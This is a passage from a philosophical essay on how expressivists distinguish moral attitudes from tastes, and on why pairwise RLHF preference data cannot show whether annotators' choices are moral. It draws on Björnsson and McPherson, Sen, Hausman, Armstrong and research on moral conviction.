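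Blackburn recommended giving up the search for a definition. He thought an ethic might express itself in disdain instead of anger, or in dull administrative controls. But an annotator can disdain a joke for being feeble, so Blackburn needed a way to tell which disdain is moral, and he suggested looking at where the attitude came from. Antti Kauppinen developed this idea in detail. In his version, moral disapproval typically results from simulating the anger, gratitude or disgust that an informed and unbiased person would feel in the place of those affected. Björnsson and McPherson respond by imagining a society whose members instead identify with everyone involved and weigh their preferences, as Hare recommended. These people end up with much the same aversions, anger and guilt as we do, and we seem able to disagree with them about what is wrong even though their attitudes have a different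 source.

Merli concludes that our intuitions about who has moral concepts do not follow people's desire-like states. If he is right, expressivists lose much of the advantage they claimed from disagreement, since small changes in attitude cause them the same trouble that small changes in the facts caused their opponents. Expressivists also need to know which attitude a moral judgement is to explain why it motivates.

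Alston's older dilemma starts from a circularity that troubled the emotivists, who had to recognise moral judgements before they could recognise moral attitudes. He considered avoiding it by defining a moral attitude by the reasons that count for or against it, for example by saying that only reasons about other people's interests are relevant. But this conflicts with the emotivists' view that a reason bears on a moral judgement only for people with suitable attitudes. On that view, the illegality of driving at 80 miles an hour counts against the driver only for those who care about the law. Under the new definition, the harm to others counts whatever anyone's attitudes are, and the illegality counts only if it affects someone's interests. Alston also doubted that such a definition could be neutral. He suspected that anyone who limits moral reasons to people's interests is taking a moral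 position, not explaining the word "moral".

### Beauty and moral goodness

Art criticism poses a related difficulty, because expressivists usually explain judgements of beauty in the same way as moral judgements. Harold (2008), in *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?*, asks how a person's attitudes should respond to each other instead of looking for a special emotion. He adapts a distinction of Gibbard's to separate normative attitudes from likings. A person accepts a norm consciously and is disposed to avow it, but may have an inclination without noticing it. An annotator may wince at slang in a response without accepting any norm against it.

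Harold's method for telling moral attitudes from aesthetic ones uses two imaginary people. Adam condemns torture without exception. He also disapproves of any moral attitude that makes no exception for cases where sticking to it has worse consequences than abandoning it. When he becomes convinced that torture sometimes has better consequences than the alternatives, he comes to disapprove of his own condemnation. Betty thinks the poet John Ogilby is better than Milton. After reading Hume's essay on taste, she decides that a good reader would follow the experts, and finds that they all prefer Milton. She then comes to disapprove of her admiration for Ogilby.

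Using Blackburn's notation, in which B! stands for booing something, H! for cheering it, and the vertical bars for an attitude treated as an object, Harold writes their states as follows:

- Adam: B!(torture) and B!(|B!(torture)|)
- Betty: H!(Ogilby) and B!(|H!(Ogilby)|)

Adam disapproves of his own condemnation of torture, and Betty disapproves of her own admiration for Ogilby. Harold thinks that Adam should give up his attitude but that Betty need not give up hers. He calls attitudes like Adam's compliant and attitudes like Betty's recalcitrant.

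His explanation is that experience has a special authority in matters of beauty. If a trusted friend says that a painting is beautiful, we have some reason to believe it. But if we then look at it and see only ugliness, our own experience overrides the friend's word. First-hand experience does not have this authority in moral judgement. We can condemn torture that we never saw, and we can discount the fact that an act seemed fine when we watched it.

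Harold's rule gives a plausible result for the annotator who laughs at the cruel joke. She may think she ought not to find it funny and still find it funny without any fault in her reasoning. But if she decides her disapproval is mere prudery, it would be odd for her to keep disapproving of the joke. Harold expects amusement to be recalcitrant, though he doubts that finding something funny is a normative attitude.

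Adam's case is less convincing than Betty's, because his horror of torture may be a good reason to doubt his principle about consequences. Moral philosophers often reject a principle because it gives a terrible result in a particular case. Harold argues that the higher-order attitude should take priority because it is closer to the person's true self, an idea he takes from Frankfurt. Watson's objection to Frankfurt, that an attitude does not gain authority just by being about another attitude, therefore applies to Harold too.

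Harold admits that his rule cannot separate moral attitudes from prudential ones, which also seem to be compliant. For example, a person who learns that her fear of flying is groundless should stop thinking that it is imprudent to fly. He therefore sketches a further rule, a version of Stevenson's demand on other people. From a moral attitude in favour of something, one may infer approval of everyone's adopting that attitude, but one may not infer this from a prudential attitude. The two rules together sort cases better than the second does alone, because someone who wants the whole world to love old buildings need not stop loving them if she comes to think that she should. The stickler is still a problem, because she wants everyone to use apostrophes correctly and would presumably have to stop disapproving of errors if she decided that the apostrophe rule was pointless.

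The account is more useful for words that mix morality and taste. Harold discusses the word "sentimental", which can criticise either the way a story is told or the morality behind it. His characters Colin and Debbie both fail to find a Coleridge poem sentimental, and both decide that they ought to. Colin feels pressure to change his attitude and Debbie does not, so Harold suggests that his attitude is moral and hers aesthetic. Annotators who call a chatbot's answer preachy could differ in the same way, with one objecting to the chatbot's presumption and another finding the tone grating.

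### A cluster with a job

Björnsson and McPherson accept that no single attitude is present in every moral judgement. They describe five features of the typical judgement that an act is wrong, and then explain why we also count less typical judgements as moral.

1. Aversion. Other things being equal, the judge prefers that the act not happen, or wishes that it had not happened.
2. Personal-level acceptance. She accepts the judgement, which is different from the act merely feeling wrong to her. Similarly, a person may accept that an oar in water is straight although it looks bent.
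3. Engagement. She treats her grounds as grounds for other people to agree, and she is disposed to argue with those who do not.
4. Distinctive grounds. She perceives or believes that someone intentionally harmed others or what they care about, or risked doing so, or that someone ignored a boundary that is important for sustaining social cooperation.
5. Social hostility. She is disposed to respond against the wrongdoer, from withholding small kindnesses to ostracism or violence. The disposition may also be conditional, as when she will think less of him unless he apologises. She is also somewhat hostile to people who see nothing wrong with the act.

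A theatre critic who thinks a dancer ruined the ballet may have aversion, acceptance and engagement, but moral judgements differ from hers in their grounds and in social hostility. The category of harm and cooperation can include sexual and dietary rules. If people believe that a god will punish the whole community for one person's impurity, these rules protect cooperation as they understand it.

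Björnsson and McPherson propose that these features form a single psychological kind because each makes the others more likely, and that human psychology developed this way because people need to cooperate. Hostility towards people who harm others or break shared rules helps protect cooperation, but it is dangerous because the target may retaliate. If others join in, each person's risk falls and the wrongdoer faces a greater penalty, which gives people a reason to be hostile to those who tolerate wrongdoing. Guilt tends to calm others' anger by showing that the wrongdoer has already taken the rule to heart. People who are averse to breaking the rules are more reliable partners. And because it is often unclear which rules make cooperation possible, people need to give each other reasons and change their attitudes in response.

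Aesthetic judgements, by contrast, depend mainly on how things strike us, and they guide choices such as which films to see and museums to visit. Other people's plans rarely depend on these choices, so little supports hostility towards someone with bad taste. Björnsson and McPherson also recognise "quasi-moral" judgements, which protect cooperation within families, gangs, professions or groups of sports fans. These cover a narrower range of harms than moral judgements and involve less intolerance of outsiders. A newspaper editor's severity about apostrophes may be quasi-moral, which would explain why it resembles moral disapproval without seeming quite the same.

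The account still has to explain the imagined societies, whose judgements lack one or more of the features. Björnsson and McPherson answer that when we classify someone as making a moral judgement, we expect to be able to argue with her and influence her. If her attitudes are fairly close to the typical ones, argument and social pressure may bring them closer, so it is useful to treat her as a participant. They call this the functional demand for accommodation. It predicts that people will count judges who depart slightly from the typical case as making moral judgements, exclude those who depart radically, and be unsure about those in between.

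| Feature | Departure that people accept easily | Departure that causes doubt or rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion | One person minds the act less than another does | She has no preference against the act, and nothing explains why |
| Personal-level acceptance | She accepts the judgement without having her reasons in mind | She feels guilty about an act but rejects the view of it that causes her guilt |
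| Engagement | She is reluctant to argue about it | She treats every moral view as relative to a person or culture and never confronts anyone else's with her own |
| Distinctive grounds | Only consequences count for her, or only duties | She thinks it good in itself to clasp one's hands three times a day |
| Social hostility | She feels contempt instead of resentment | Her use of "wrong" has no link to anything that discourages the act |

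The hand-clasping example comes from Philippa Foot, who argued that we cannot understand such a view as moral unless the person sees some further point in the act. A group that objects to harm only if the victims belong to a religious or genetic elite falls between the extremes. We may say that its members are mistaken about who matters morally, or that they have no concept of moral wrongness and care only about their elite.

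Some people seem to make moral judgements with neither aversion nor hostility, and arguing with them might be useless. Björnsson and McPherson address such cases by comparing moral judgements to things that we classify by their function, such as hearts and cars. A nearly finished car without a steering wheel is still a car, and so is a wrecked one. An artificial heart counts as a heart partly because its makers intend it to be one. Similarly, a child who is still learning right from wrong is acquiring the full capacity for moral judgement, and a person who has lost all motivation once had it. A psychopath who argues about right and wrong may intend to make the same judgements as everyone else, though people are less sure that he succeeds. This explains why we are more willing to accept that an amoralist among us makes moral judgements than that a whole society of amoralists does, because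 that society's judgements never worked in the usual way.

### Objections, and the appeal to content

The theory gives up the usual expressivist claim that the parties to a moral disagreement share one type of attitude. Björnsson and McPherson even allow that some states involving no distinctive desire-like attitude count as moral judgements, because those states have moral grounds and respond to moral argument. They still call their view non-cognitivist, because a practical function unifies the class of moral judgements. But allowing moral judgements without a desire-like attitude weakens the reason for treating preferences as a record of morality. If some moral judgements involve no favouring or rejecting, even a complete record of a person's preferences could miss some of her moral judgements.

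Björnsson and McPherson's account of the grounds also brings back Alston's objection, since it links moral judgements to certain reasons and not others. They can reply that these grounds are typical of moral judgements but not required for all of them. This seems to answer Alston's charge that the definition takes a moral position, because people on opposite sides of a moral dispute can both satisfy it. However, the claim that the features reinforce each other needs evidence, and Björnsson and McPherson acknowledge that their support for it is largely armchair reflection. If psychologists found that the features vary independently, the theory would list them without explaining why they belong together.

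A cognitivist, who thinks that moral judgements are beliefs, has a simpler explanation. Jones's two attitudes differ because one concerns moral wrongness and the other concerns the quality of films. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitivist must still explain what makes a proposition a moral one. Sebastian Köhler argued in 2013 that cognitivists and expressivists have parallel options. A cognitivist can posit moral facts of a unique kind or identify them with ordinary facts, and an expressivist can posit a unique moral attitude or analyse it into familiar ones.

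*The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, a later handbook chapter by Björnsson, examines whether moral attitudes can be told apart from mere likings by their content. When two people multiply 936 by 724, they are trying to get the same thing right, so if they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. When two hungry people each ask whether the vending machine contains anything tasty, each is looking for something that suits his own taste, so they can give the same answer and only one of them be right. If moral judgements were like the multiplication, we could identify them by what everyone who makes them is trying to get right. But people who disagree about what we owe to refugees sometimes appeal to different things at the most basic level, such as rights, hypothetical agreements or enlightened self-interest. Björnsson takes this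 as some evidence that they are not all trying to get the same thing right.

Cognitivists can reply that people may share a subject without sharing a conception of it, as people could refer to water before they knew its composition. Perhaps everyone who calls an act wrong intends to talk about whatever others are talking about when they use the word. Björnsson objects that this leaves open what the others are talking about, and whether they are all talking about the same thing. He considers the issue unsettled but sees little positive evidence for a shared content. So the appeal to content does not yet give cognitivists a clear advantage. They are right, however, that the subject of a judgement helps us to recognise it as moral. Björnsson and McPherson include this in their account as the distinctive grounds.

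Not every later non-cognitivist has tried to solve the problem. In *The Unity of Moral Attitudes*, Shiller proposes that moral concepts serve to influence action rather than represent the world. He uses this to explain how we can wonder whether something is wrong, or regret that it is, as well as judge that it is. He leaves open what distinguishes moral judgements from other motivating attitudes, and says that existing proposals can answer that question.

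### Asking an annotator about a cluster

The cluster view seems the most defensible of these accounts, because it can include the contemptuous and the preventive societies and still exclude the theatre critic. It also implies that no single question can detect a moral attitude, which is inconvenient for anyone studying preference data. Suppose a researcher interviews annotators who picked the polite refusal over the cruel joke. If she asks whether the user should feel guilty, she will miss an annotator who thinks in terms of contempt and shame. If she asks whether he deserves some penalty, she will miss an annotator who only wants to prevent such jokes. If she asks whether everyone ought to agree, she will wrongly include the apostrophe stickler, and miss an annotator who disapproves of the joke but is reluctant to judge for other people. Asking whether the joke is wrong is more direct, but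 people also call spellings and chess moves wrong.

She could ask several of these questions together. If Björnsson and McPherson are right that the features reinforce each other, an annotator who shows two or three of them probably has the rest, and a short interview would identify the typical cases. More questions would not settle the marginal cases, because on this view the moral attitude has no sharp boundary. Researchers could also reasonably disagree about how much weight to give each feature.

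The click gives much less information than the interview. At most, it shows that the annotator was more averse to the joke than to the refusal, and both moral disapproval and ordinary dislike involve aversion.

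## What a choice between two answers can and cannot show

When 75 of 100 annotators picked the polite refusal over the cruel joke, the refusal scored about 1.1 higher, whatever their reasons. The gap is the same for one annotator who sees the pair many times and, because she sometimes clicks in haste, picks the refusal only three times out of four. She may prefer the refusal because she finds the joke unfunny or because she thinks it is wrong to humiliate a colleague.

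Statisticians say that data fail to identify a quantity if two different values of it give every possible observation the same probability. Clicks on this pair fail to identify the annotator's motive because either motive would produce the same 75% rate. More clicks of the same kind only give the developer a more precise estimate of that rate, to within about 8 percentage points after 100 clicks and less than one after 10,000.

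### What a comparison leaves out

Calling an act wrong doesn't compare it with another act, whereas choosing between two responses only compares them. Suppose both responses are jokes at the colleague's expense and one is milder. An annotator who thinks the chatbot should have written neither will pick the milder one, and so will an annotator who thinks both are harmless but finds the milder one wittier. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores, so no point on its scale separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that developers often record only which response won, and not by how much or how good the two were on average. Including a refusal among the options gives a partial reference point, since an annotator can rank both jokes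 below it, but she may do that because she likes how politely it is worded.

Comparisons also don't show how strongly a person feels, and Stevenson thought feeling was stronger in moral approval than in liking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the model of choice that alignment researchers use most, called Boltzmann rationality. In this model the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × *U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better option. With two options, the probability depends only on β times the difference in utility. A careful annotator with β = 1 and a difference of 1.1 picks the refusal 75% of the time, and so does a hasty annotator with β = 0.5 and a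 difference of 2.2. They choose the refusal equally often, even though the hasty annotator may be appalled by the joke and the careful one only a little bored by it.

If β can be negative, even the direction of the preference is in doubt. Someone who prefers the joke by 1.1 but tends to choose against her own preferences, with β = −1, also picks the refusal 75% of the time. Nobody believes that annotators behave like this, but our reason is what we know about people, not the clicks. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favouring simpler explanations does not exclude the possibility that people minimise the satisfaction of their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who cite this result, suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. This may help to recover what someone prefers,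 but it does less to show whether the preference is moral, since people also think carefully about matters of taste, such as wine.

### Taste and morals as two weights

Varied pairs can give more information than one pair repeated. Suppose somebody has scored each response for taste, meaning how witty or well written it is, and for kindness, meaning how well it treats the people it affects. Suppose too that an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the two:

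reward = *t* × taste + *m* × kindness

Her choice between responses X and Y then depends on *t* × (difference in taste) + *m* × (difference in kindness). The table shows what percentage of the time each of three imaginary annotators picks X. One cares only about taste (*t* = 1.1, *m* = 0), one only about kindness (*t* = 0, *m* = 1.1), and one about both equally (*t* = *m* = 0.55).

| Pair | Taste, X minus Y | Kindness, X minus Y | Taste only | Kindness only | Both equally |
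|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. X is wittier and kinder | +1 | +1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2. X is much wittier and much kinder | +2 | +2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. X is kinder, Y is wittier | −1 | +1 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 4. X is wittier, and they are equally kind | +1 | 0 | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| 5. X is kinder, and they are equally witty | 0 | +1 | 50% | 75% | 63% |

If the dataset contains only pairs like 1 and 2, where taste and kindness move together, the three annotators make the same choices, and the developer can infer only that the two weights sum to 1.1. Adding one pair where taste and kindness favor different answers is enough to determine each weight. For example, an annotator who picks X 75% of the time in pair 1 has *t* + *m* = 1.1. If she picks X half the time in pair 3, then *m* − *t* = 0, so each weight is 0.55. In general, the developer can separate two weights if the differences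 in one pair are not a fixed multiple of the differences in another. To separate ten weights, she needs at least ten pairs whose differences are linearly independent.

Real data may only barely meet this condition. Suppose 950 of 1,000 comparisons resemble pair 1 and 50 resemble pair 3. The 950 give a close estimate of the sum of the weights, but only the 50 help show how that sum divides between kindness and taste. If the annotator picks the kinder response in 25 of those 50, the margin of error puts her underlying rate between about 36% and 64%. That range rules out an annotator who cares only about taste, but not one who gives taste three times the weight of kindness, since she would pick the kinder response about 37% of the time.

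Developers usually pool clicks from many people, which creates a further ambiguity. If half the annotators care only about taste and half only about kindness, the pool picks the kinder response in pair 3 half the time. A pool of people who each care equally about both would do the same. On pair 4, the divided pool picks the wittier response 62.5% of the time and the undivided pool 63.4%, a difference that takes many thousands of clicks to detect. A developer who records which annotator made each choice can easily tell the pools apart, because each person's choices in the divided pool reflect only taste or only kindness.

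Real reward models work from the text and do not receive separate scores for taste and kindness. If witty responses in the data are nearly always kind, the model may learn to reward wit, kindness or any mixture of the two. All of these fit the training pairs about equally well, but they would score a witty but cruel response differently.

Even exact weights would not show which annotators hold moral attitudes. The weight *m* measures how much an annotator's choices respond to kindness in a text, and people respond to kindness for different reasons. Amartya Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If news of torture makes someone ill and she tries to stop it, she acts from sympathy, since her own welfare is affected. If the news leaves her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is prepared to act against it, she shows commitment. An annotator may reject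 the cruel joke because reading it upsets her or because she thinks cruelty is wrong, and both reasons may give *m* = 1.1. One could try to separate them by asking whether she would still object to a joke she would never have to see. A comparison cannot include that case, because she has to read both responses to compare them.

### What RLHF takes for granted

Lambert and colleagues distinguish the explicit assumptions of the theories behind RLHF from its presumptions, which are premises built into common practice. They list six presumptions:

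1. Finite data are enough to reach optimal solutions in complex environments.
2. Reward remains a workable target although users' preferences shift with time and context.
3. Pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values.
4. One model can represent many users by aggregating and comparing their individual utilities.
5. The only preferences in the model are those in the data that developers collected for training it.
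6. RLHF extracts users' preferences uniformly.

As the table shows, whether pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values depends on which pairs people compare. The claim about aggregation is doubtful because, as the divided pool illustrates, a single score makes a moral disagreement between two groups look like mild indecision in everyone. The claim that all the preferences come from the collected data is especially doubtful here. If the clicks don't show whether wit or kindness earned the reward, something else has to settle it, possibly the language model that developers copied to make the reward model. Lambert and colleagues ask how the biases of different base models affect the reward models built on them. They also ask whether instructions about healthcare should count the same as instructions about food choices, which is close to asking whether a moral view should count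 the same as a taste.

They also quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, who described reward modelling as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" provided that people supply enough feedback. That condition is too weak if taste and kindness favour the same answer in every pair, because more such pairs would not show which of the two people were choosing by.

### Looking for the marks of a moral attitude

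Universalizability, the requirement to make the same judgment when the roles are swapped, is the mark of a moral attitude that a developer could most easily test with comparisons. Suppose Tom asks a chatbot for a joke about Nadia's accent, and Nadia then asks for the same joke about Tom's. An annotator who prefers a refusal on principle should prefer it in both cases. If she prefers it only when Nadia is the target, she may be favouring Nadia.

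An annotator who prefers the refusal when the joke is about Nadia's accent, but not when it is about Tom's, may think that the cases differ because people have mocked Nadia's accent for years and nobody has ever noticed Tom's. Hare's requirement covers only cases with the same relevant features, and whether this feature is relevant is itself a moral question. Her choices may also differ by chance. An annotator who picks the refusal 75% of the time will give different answers to two identical prompts 37.5% of the time, so the developer needs many swapped pairs before inconsistency is evidence against a moral attitude. Consistency is little evidence for one, because an annotator who merely finds jokes about accents stale will also choose the refusal in both cases.

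Overridingness could show up in pairs where a principle conflicts with something else the annotator likes. In a weighted sum with finite weights, a large enough advantage in taste always outweighs a given disadvantage in kindness. An annotator who weights both equally will pick the refusal only 25% of the time if it is one point kinder but the joke is three points wittier. An annotator with an overriding principle would pick the refusal however witty the joke was. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention lexicographic orderings, in which some values matter infinitely more than others, as one way to represent such a person. If the jokes in the data are only moderately funny, a large finite weight looks the same as an infinite one, so the developer would need some very funny cruel jokes to see the difference. She would also need to rule out plain revulsion, which can be just as hard to outweigh.

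Several other marks of a moral attitude concern people who do not appear in the comparison. Stevenson's demand and Blackburn's staircase depend on how the annotator regards those who disagree with her, but she normally does not see anyone else's choices. Gibbard's account depends on whether she thinks the colleague could fairly resent the user, and she cannot record that by choosing one of the two answers.

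Higher-order attitudes can influence a choice without being visible in it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), an essay on Sen's argument, gives the example of someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more. She may order the vegetarian dish for that reason although she would rather eat the lamb, and a waiter could not tell her from a customer who loves vegetables. Likewise, an annotator who laughs at the joke and wishes she had not may pick the refusal for that reason, and her click will look the same as that of a colleague who did not find the joke funny. If she picks the joke but regrets laughing, her click will look the same as that of someone with no regrets. According to Lambert and colleagues, a minority of economists think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. They add that RLHF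 does not reflect this view.

### Texts and acts

The annotator compares two texts, but people usually morally approve of acts and those who perform them. Hare's creditor considers imprisoning a debtor, and the widow in Gibbard's case insults a friend. In the case of the cruel joke, the user asks for it and the chatbot supplies it. An annotator may be judging either of these acts, or only the words on the screen.

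An annotator can prefer a piece of fiction without approving of the attitudes it expresses. If a user wants a speech for the villain of a play, the better speech may be the more hateful one, and an annotator who picks it for the writing need not approve of the hatred. Another annotator may pick a feeble speech because she thinks chatbots should not write hateful material even for the stage, in which case she is judging the act of supplying it. The dataset will then contain opposite choices between the same two texts, although the annotators may agree completely about how wicked the villain is and which speech is better written.

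Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe most RLHF comparisons as judgements of goodness of a kind, such as how well a response follows the instructions or how well a robot achieves its goal. They contrast these with judgements of what is good without qualification, or good for the user as a whole. For example, the annotator may choose the joke because it is a good joke and still think it would have been better if nobody had written it. Judgements of goodness of a kind can include moral considerations when the kind has moral standards, as the role of doctor does. Whether chatbot answers are such a kind depends largely on the instructions that annotators receive.

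### Whether preferences already include morality

One can object that trying to separate taste from morality in a preference is a mistake. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguishes four concepts of preference.

| Concept | Hausman's example | The same concept in the joke case |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment comparison | His dog prefers ground beef to dry dog food | The annotator enjoys reading the joke more than the refusal |
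| Comparative evaluation | Margaret Thatcher judges one policy superior to another | She judges the refusal better, in one respect or in every respect that matters to her |
| Favouring | A hiring policy gives members of a racial minority a better chance | She gives priority to refusals under a rule, whatever she thinks of them |
| Choice ranking | A diner who is offered soup or salad takes the soup | She clicks on the refusal |

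A comparative evaluation is partial if it uses one criterion and total if it covers every consideration the person judges relevant. Thatcher might oppose government health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political grounds, and she would have to settle that conflict to reach a total ranking. Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. Economists use preferences, together with people's beliefs and available options, to explain choices. If Jill acts on moral commitments that her preferences leave out, those preferences will not explain what she does, so preferences must include such commitments.

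Applied to RLHF, this is a serious defence of treating the data as a moral record. The annotator who rejects the joke has weighed its wit against its cruelty, and her click records the result. The developer doesn't need to extract a separate moral component, because she wants a chatbot that weighs wit against cruelty roughly as people do. An expressivist can also accept this, treating the moral attitude as one part of the overall preference.

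The defence shows that a preference can include moral considerations, but not that anyone can identify them from the choice. The choice reflects an overall judgement and doesn't reveal how much each consideration contributed. The developer needs to know this when a new case changes the proportions, as when a model trained on pairs like 1 and 2 is given a pair like 3. Annotators' beliefs complicate the matter further. One annotator may pick the joke because she assumes that the two colleagues are old friends who trade insults, and another because she does not care who gets hurt. Both judge the joke better overall, but only the second is indifferent to cruelty.

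The clicks are also probably not total evaluations. An annotator answering the question "Which response is more helpful?" makes a partial evaluation in Hausman's sense. She may pick the joke as more helpful and still reject it when she takes everything into account. Hausman also thinks that a total evaluation can rest on a whim and change when the person thinks again. So even if an annotator weighs everything before she clicks, she may not endorse her choice on reflection, and that endorsement is what distinguishes an attitude a person stands by from one she merely has.

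In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner rejects Hausman's account, arguing that preferences in economics do not need the kind of explicit definition Hausman wants. If he is right, developers can use scores that predict choices without deciding what a preference is, but they then cannot use a definition of preference to show that the scores include morality.

### Rankings of rankings

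In *Rational Fools*, Sen criticized economists for giving each person a single preference ordering and using it to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He thought that someone who made no distinction between these would be a bit of a fool. He argued that we need rankings of preference rankings to express moral judgements.

In the joke case, the annotator could rank the two responses in at least three ways. The joke comes first if she ranks them by how much they amuse her, and the refusal comes first if she ranks them by what she thinks is right. The refusal also comes first by length if it is shorter and she prefers short answers. She can then rank these rankings, for instance if she wants to act on what she thinks is right before what amuses her, and on what amuses her before length. If she picks the refusal, her choice fits the moral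 ranking and the length ranking equally well. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* quotes Sen as saying that the evidence for commitment cannot be sought "in the mere observation of actual choices" and must include introspection and discussion.

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, argues against Sen's use of several concepts of preference. He favours a single concept, together with an analysis of the many factors that determine preferences. When the reluctant vegetarian orders the vegetarian dish, Hausman can say that she prefers it overall, while Sen can say that she acts on a commitment against her preference. No record of her orders could show which of them is right. This disagreement matters less for RLHF than it seems to, because both think that explaining a person's choices requires an account of what led to them. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, formalises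 part of Sen's critique and explores other versions of the axiom that economists use to infer preferences from choices. Such an axiom can connect choices to deeper rankings only with an added assumption about how people choose.

A ranking of rankings, like Lewis's second-order desires, need not rest on moral grounds. Sen credited the economist John Harsanyi with an earlier improvement on the single ordering. Harsanyi gave each person two sets of preferences. Her subjective preferences are those she actually has, whatever their basis, and her ethical preferences are those she has when she judges impartially, as if she were equally likely to be anyone affected. Suppose the joke is worth 2 to the user and harms the colleague by 5. Someone with an equal chance of being either would expect to lose 1.5, so the user ethically prefers the refusal, even if she subjectively prefers the joke because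 it amuses her. Sen objected that Harsanyi gives no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict.

An annotator is usually neither the user nor the target, so she has no personal stake in the case. This removes one source of partiality, but Harsanyi's impartial position also requires her to give everyone's interests equal weight. She may instead ignore those interests and judge only the writing, and we do not know whether she does.

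### Where preferences come from

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that preferences are basic. They call approaches to alignment "preferentist" if they treat human preferences as an adequate representation of human values and aim to satisfy those preferences. They argue that a preference is only an ordering of two options, which could be a disposition to choose, a liking, or a judgement that one option is better all things considered. People construct such orderings from their reasons, their values, and thick concepts such as honesty and humour.

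They propose to model a decision in three stages:

1. The person evaluates the options under each concept that matters to her. The joke does well on humour and badly on kindness.
2. She commensurates these results, which means weighing them into a single ranking where she can. In some contexts she may find no way to do so.
3. She decides, and clicks.

RLHF data record only the last stage, the decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider inferring the earlier stages from decisions, but acknowledge that decisions alone might provide too little information about people's evaluative concepts. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, extends their criticism, arguing that the problem is relying on preferences without discussing what they are supposed to represent.

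The possibility that two options cannot be compared on a common scale is especially relevant to moral choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may have a preferential gap, in which she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. Li reports a study in which about half of the participants chose in ways inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. An annotator with a gap still has to click, and if she clicks at random, the reward model will score the responses as equally good. Extra pairs could reveal the gap. If she finds the joke and the refusal equally good, a slightly funnier version of the joke should make her prefer it to the refusal. If she cannot compare them, she may still have no preference after the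 improvement.

An expressivist can accept most of this argument by placing the moral attitude in the annotator's evaluation of the answers and treating the click as an indirect result. But she cannot treat even a large number of clicks as a direct record of morality, because humour, tedium and the instructions also affect how the annotator ranks the answers before choosing.

### "Moral" as a label

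Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes a different way to bring morality back into preference data in *“Moral” as a preference label*. People had asked him whether his method for combining a person's preferences would rank a taste for Abba or Beethoven as high as human rights. He answered that it should not, but that designers should not write the difference in by hand. People already label some of their preferences "moral" and want those preferences to count for more, which is a meta-preference. Armstrong wants the method to take both the label and the extra weight from the person. He also wants the result to change little if a borderline preference, such as that everyone should know their own history, gains or loses the label.

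This would spare developers the specification problem, because they would not have to define the moral attitude before using it. The apostrophe stickler's attitude would count as moral if she calls it moral. Philosophers who want to know what she means by the word will find this unsatisfying, and Armstrong does not try to answer them. He refers to a class that people label "moral", "whatever that turns out to mean".

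The extra weight in Armstrong's proposal is hard to apply to clicks. Suppose an annotator's amusement favours the joke by 1.1 and her disapproval favours the refusal by 0.8. She will pick the refusal about 43% of the time. If she wants moral preferences to count double, the refusal should lead by 0.5, and she would want the model to pick it about 62% of the time. But if she had already doubled the weight of her disapproval when she clicked, the 0.8 includes the extra weight and should not be doubled again. Her clicks don't show which of her reasons she regards as moral, or whether she has already given them the priority she thinks they deserve, so a developer would have to ask her.

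## How psychologists measure the difference between moral attitudes and preferences

Armstrong's proposal depends on people being able to say which of their preferences are moral. Psychologists have tested this by asking thousands of people about political issues and short statements. Their questions roughly test for several of the marks philosophers use to identify moral attitudes, and some of the results are relevant to expressivism.

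### Moral conviction

Moral conviction is a person's own report that an attitude rests on her beliefs about right and wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research. Researchers name an issue, such as abortion, and ask how far the person's feelings about it are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong". Some add a question about moral principles. Answers range from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). People answer such questions consistently; in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, two of them had a reliability of .83 to .87, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

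The questions leave the meaning of "moral" to the respondent, as Armstrong does. Skitka and colleagues defend this by pointing to studies in which the researchers themselves decided which issues were moral. One study of the 2004 American presidential election assumed that abortion and gay marriage were moral issues and that the Iraq war and the economy were not. It concluded that the supposedly non-moral issues mattered more to voters, without asking voters which issues they saw as moral. Two people can also hold the same position when only one of them holds it as a moral matter. For example, one person may support legal abortion simply because she would like to have the option, while another may base her view on her religion.

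To test whether moral conviction is just strong feeling, researchers separately ask people how important an issue is to them and how certain they are about it. Skitka and colleagues report that conviction still predicts behaviour when researchers hold these measures of strength constant, and that conviction and strength sometimes predict opposite things. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer the response they chose would not pick out the moral attitudes in pairwise comparisons, because an annotator can also feel strongly about bullet points.

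People with stronger convictions about an issue prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree. Researchers found this in the United States and China, and in some experiments people also sat farther away from a partner they believed held the opposite view. A 2017 study found no link between conviction and prejudice, but Skitka and colleagues respond that it did not account for whether the participants and the people they judged were on the same side. Their response is fair, since we would expect conviction to make people hostile only to opponents.

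Conviction also makes people less willing to compromise. In economic games adapted to represent political bargains, players with moral convictions bargained more aggressively against someone they thought disagreed with them, and they were less likely to settle.

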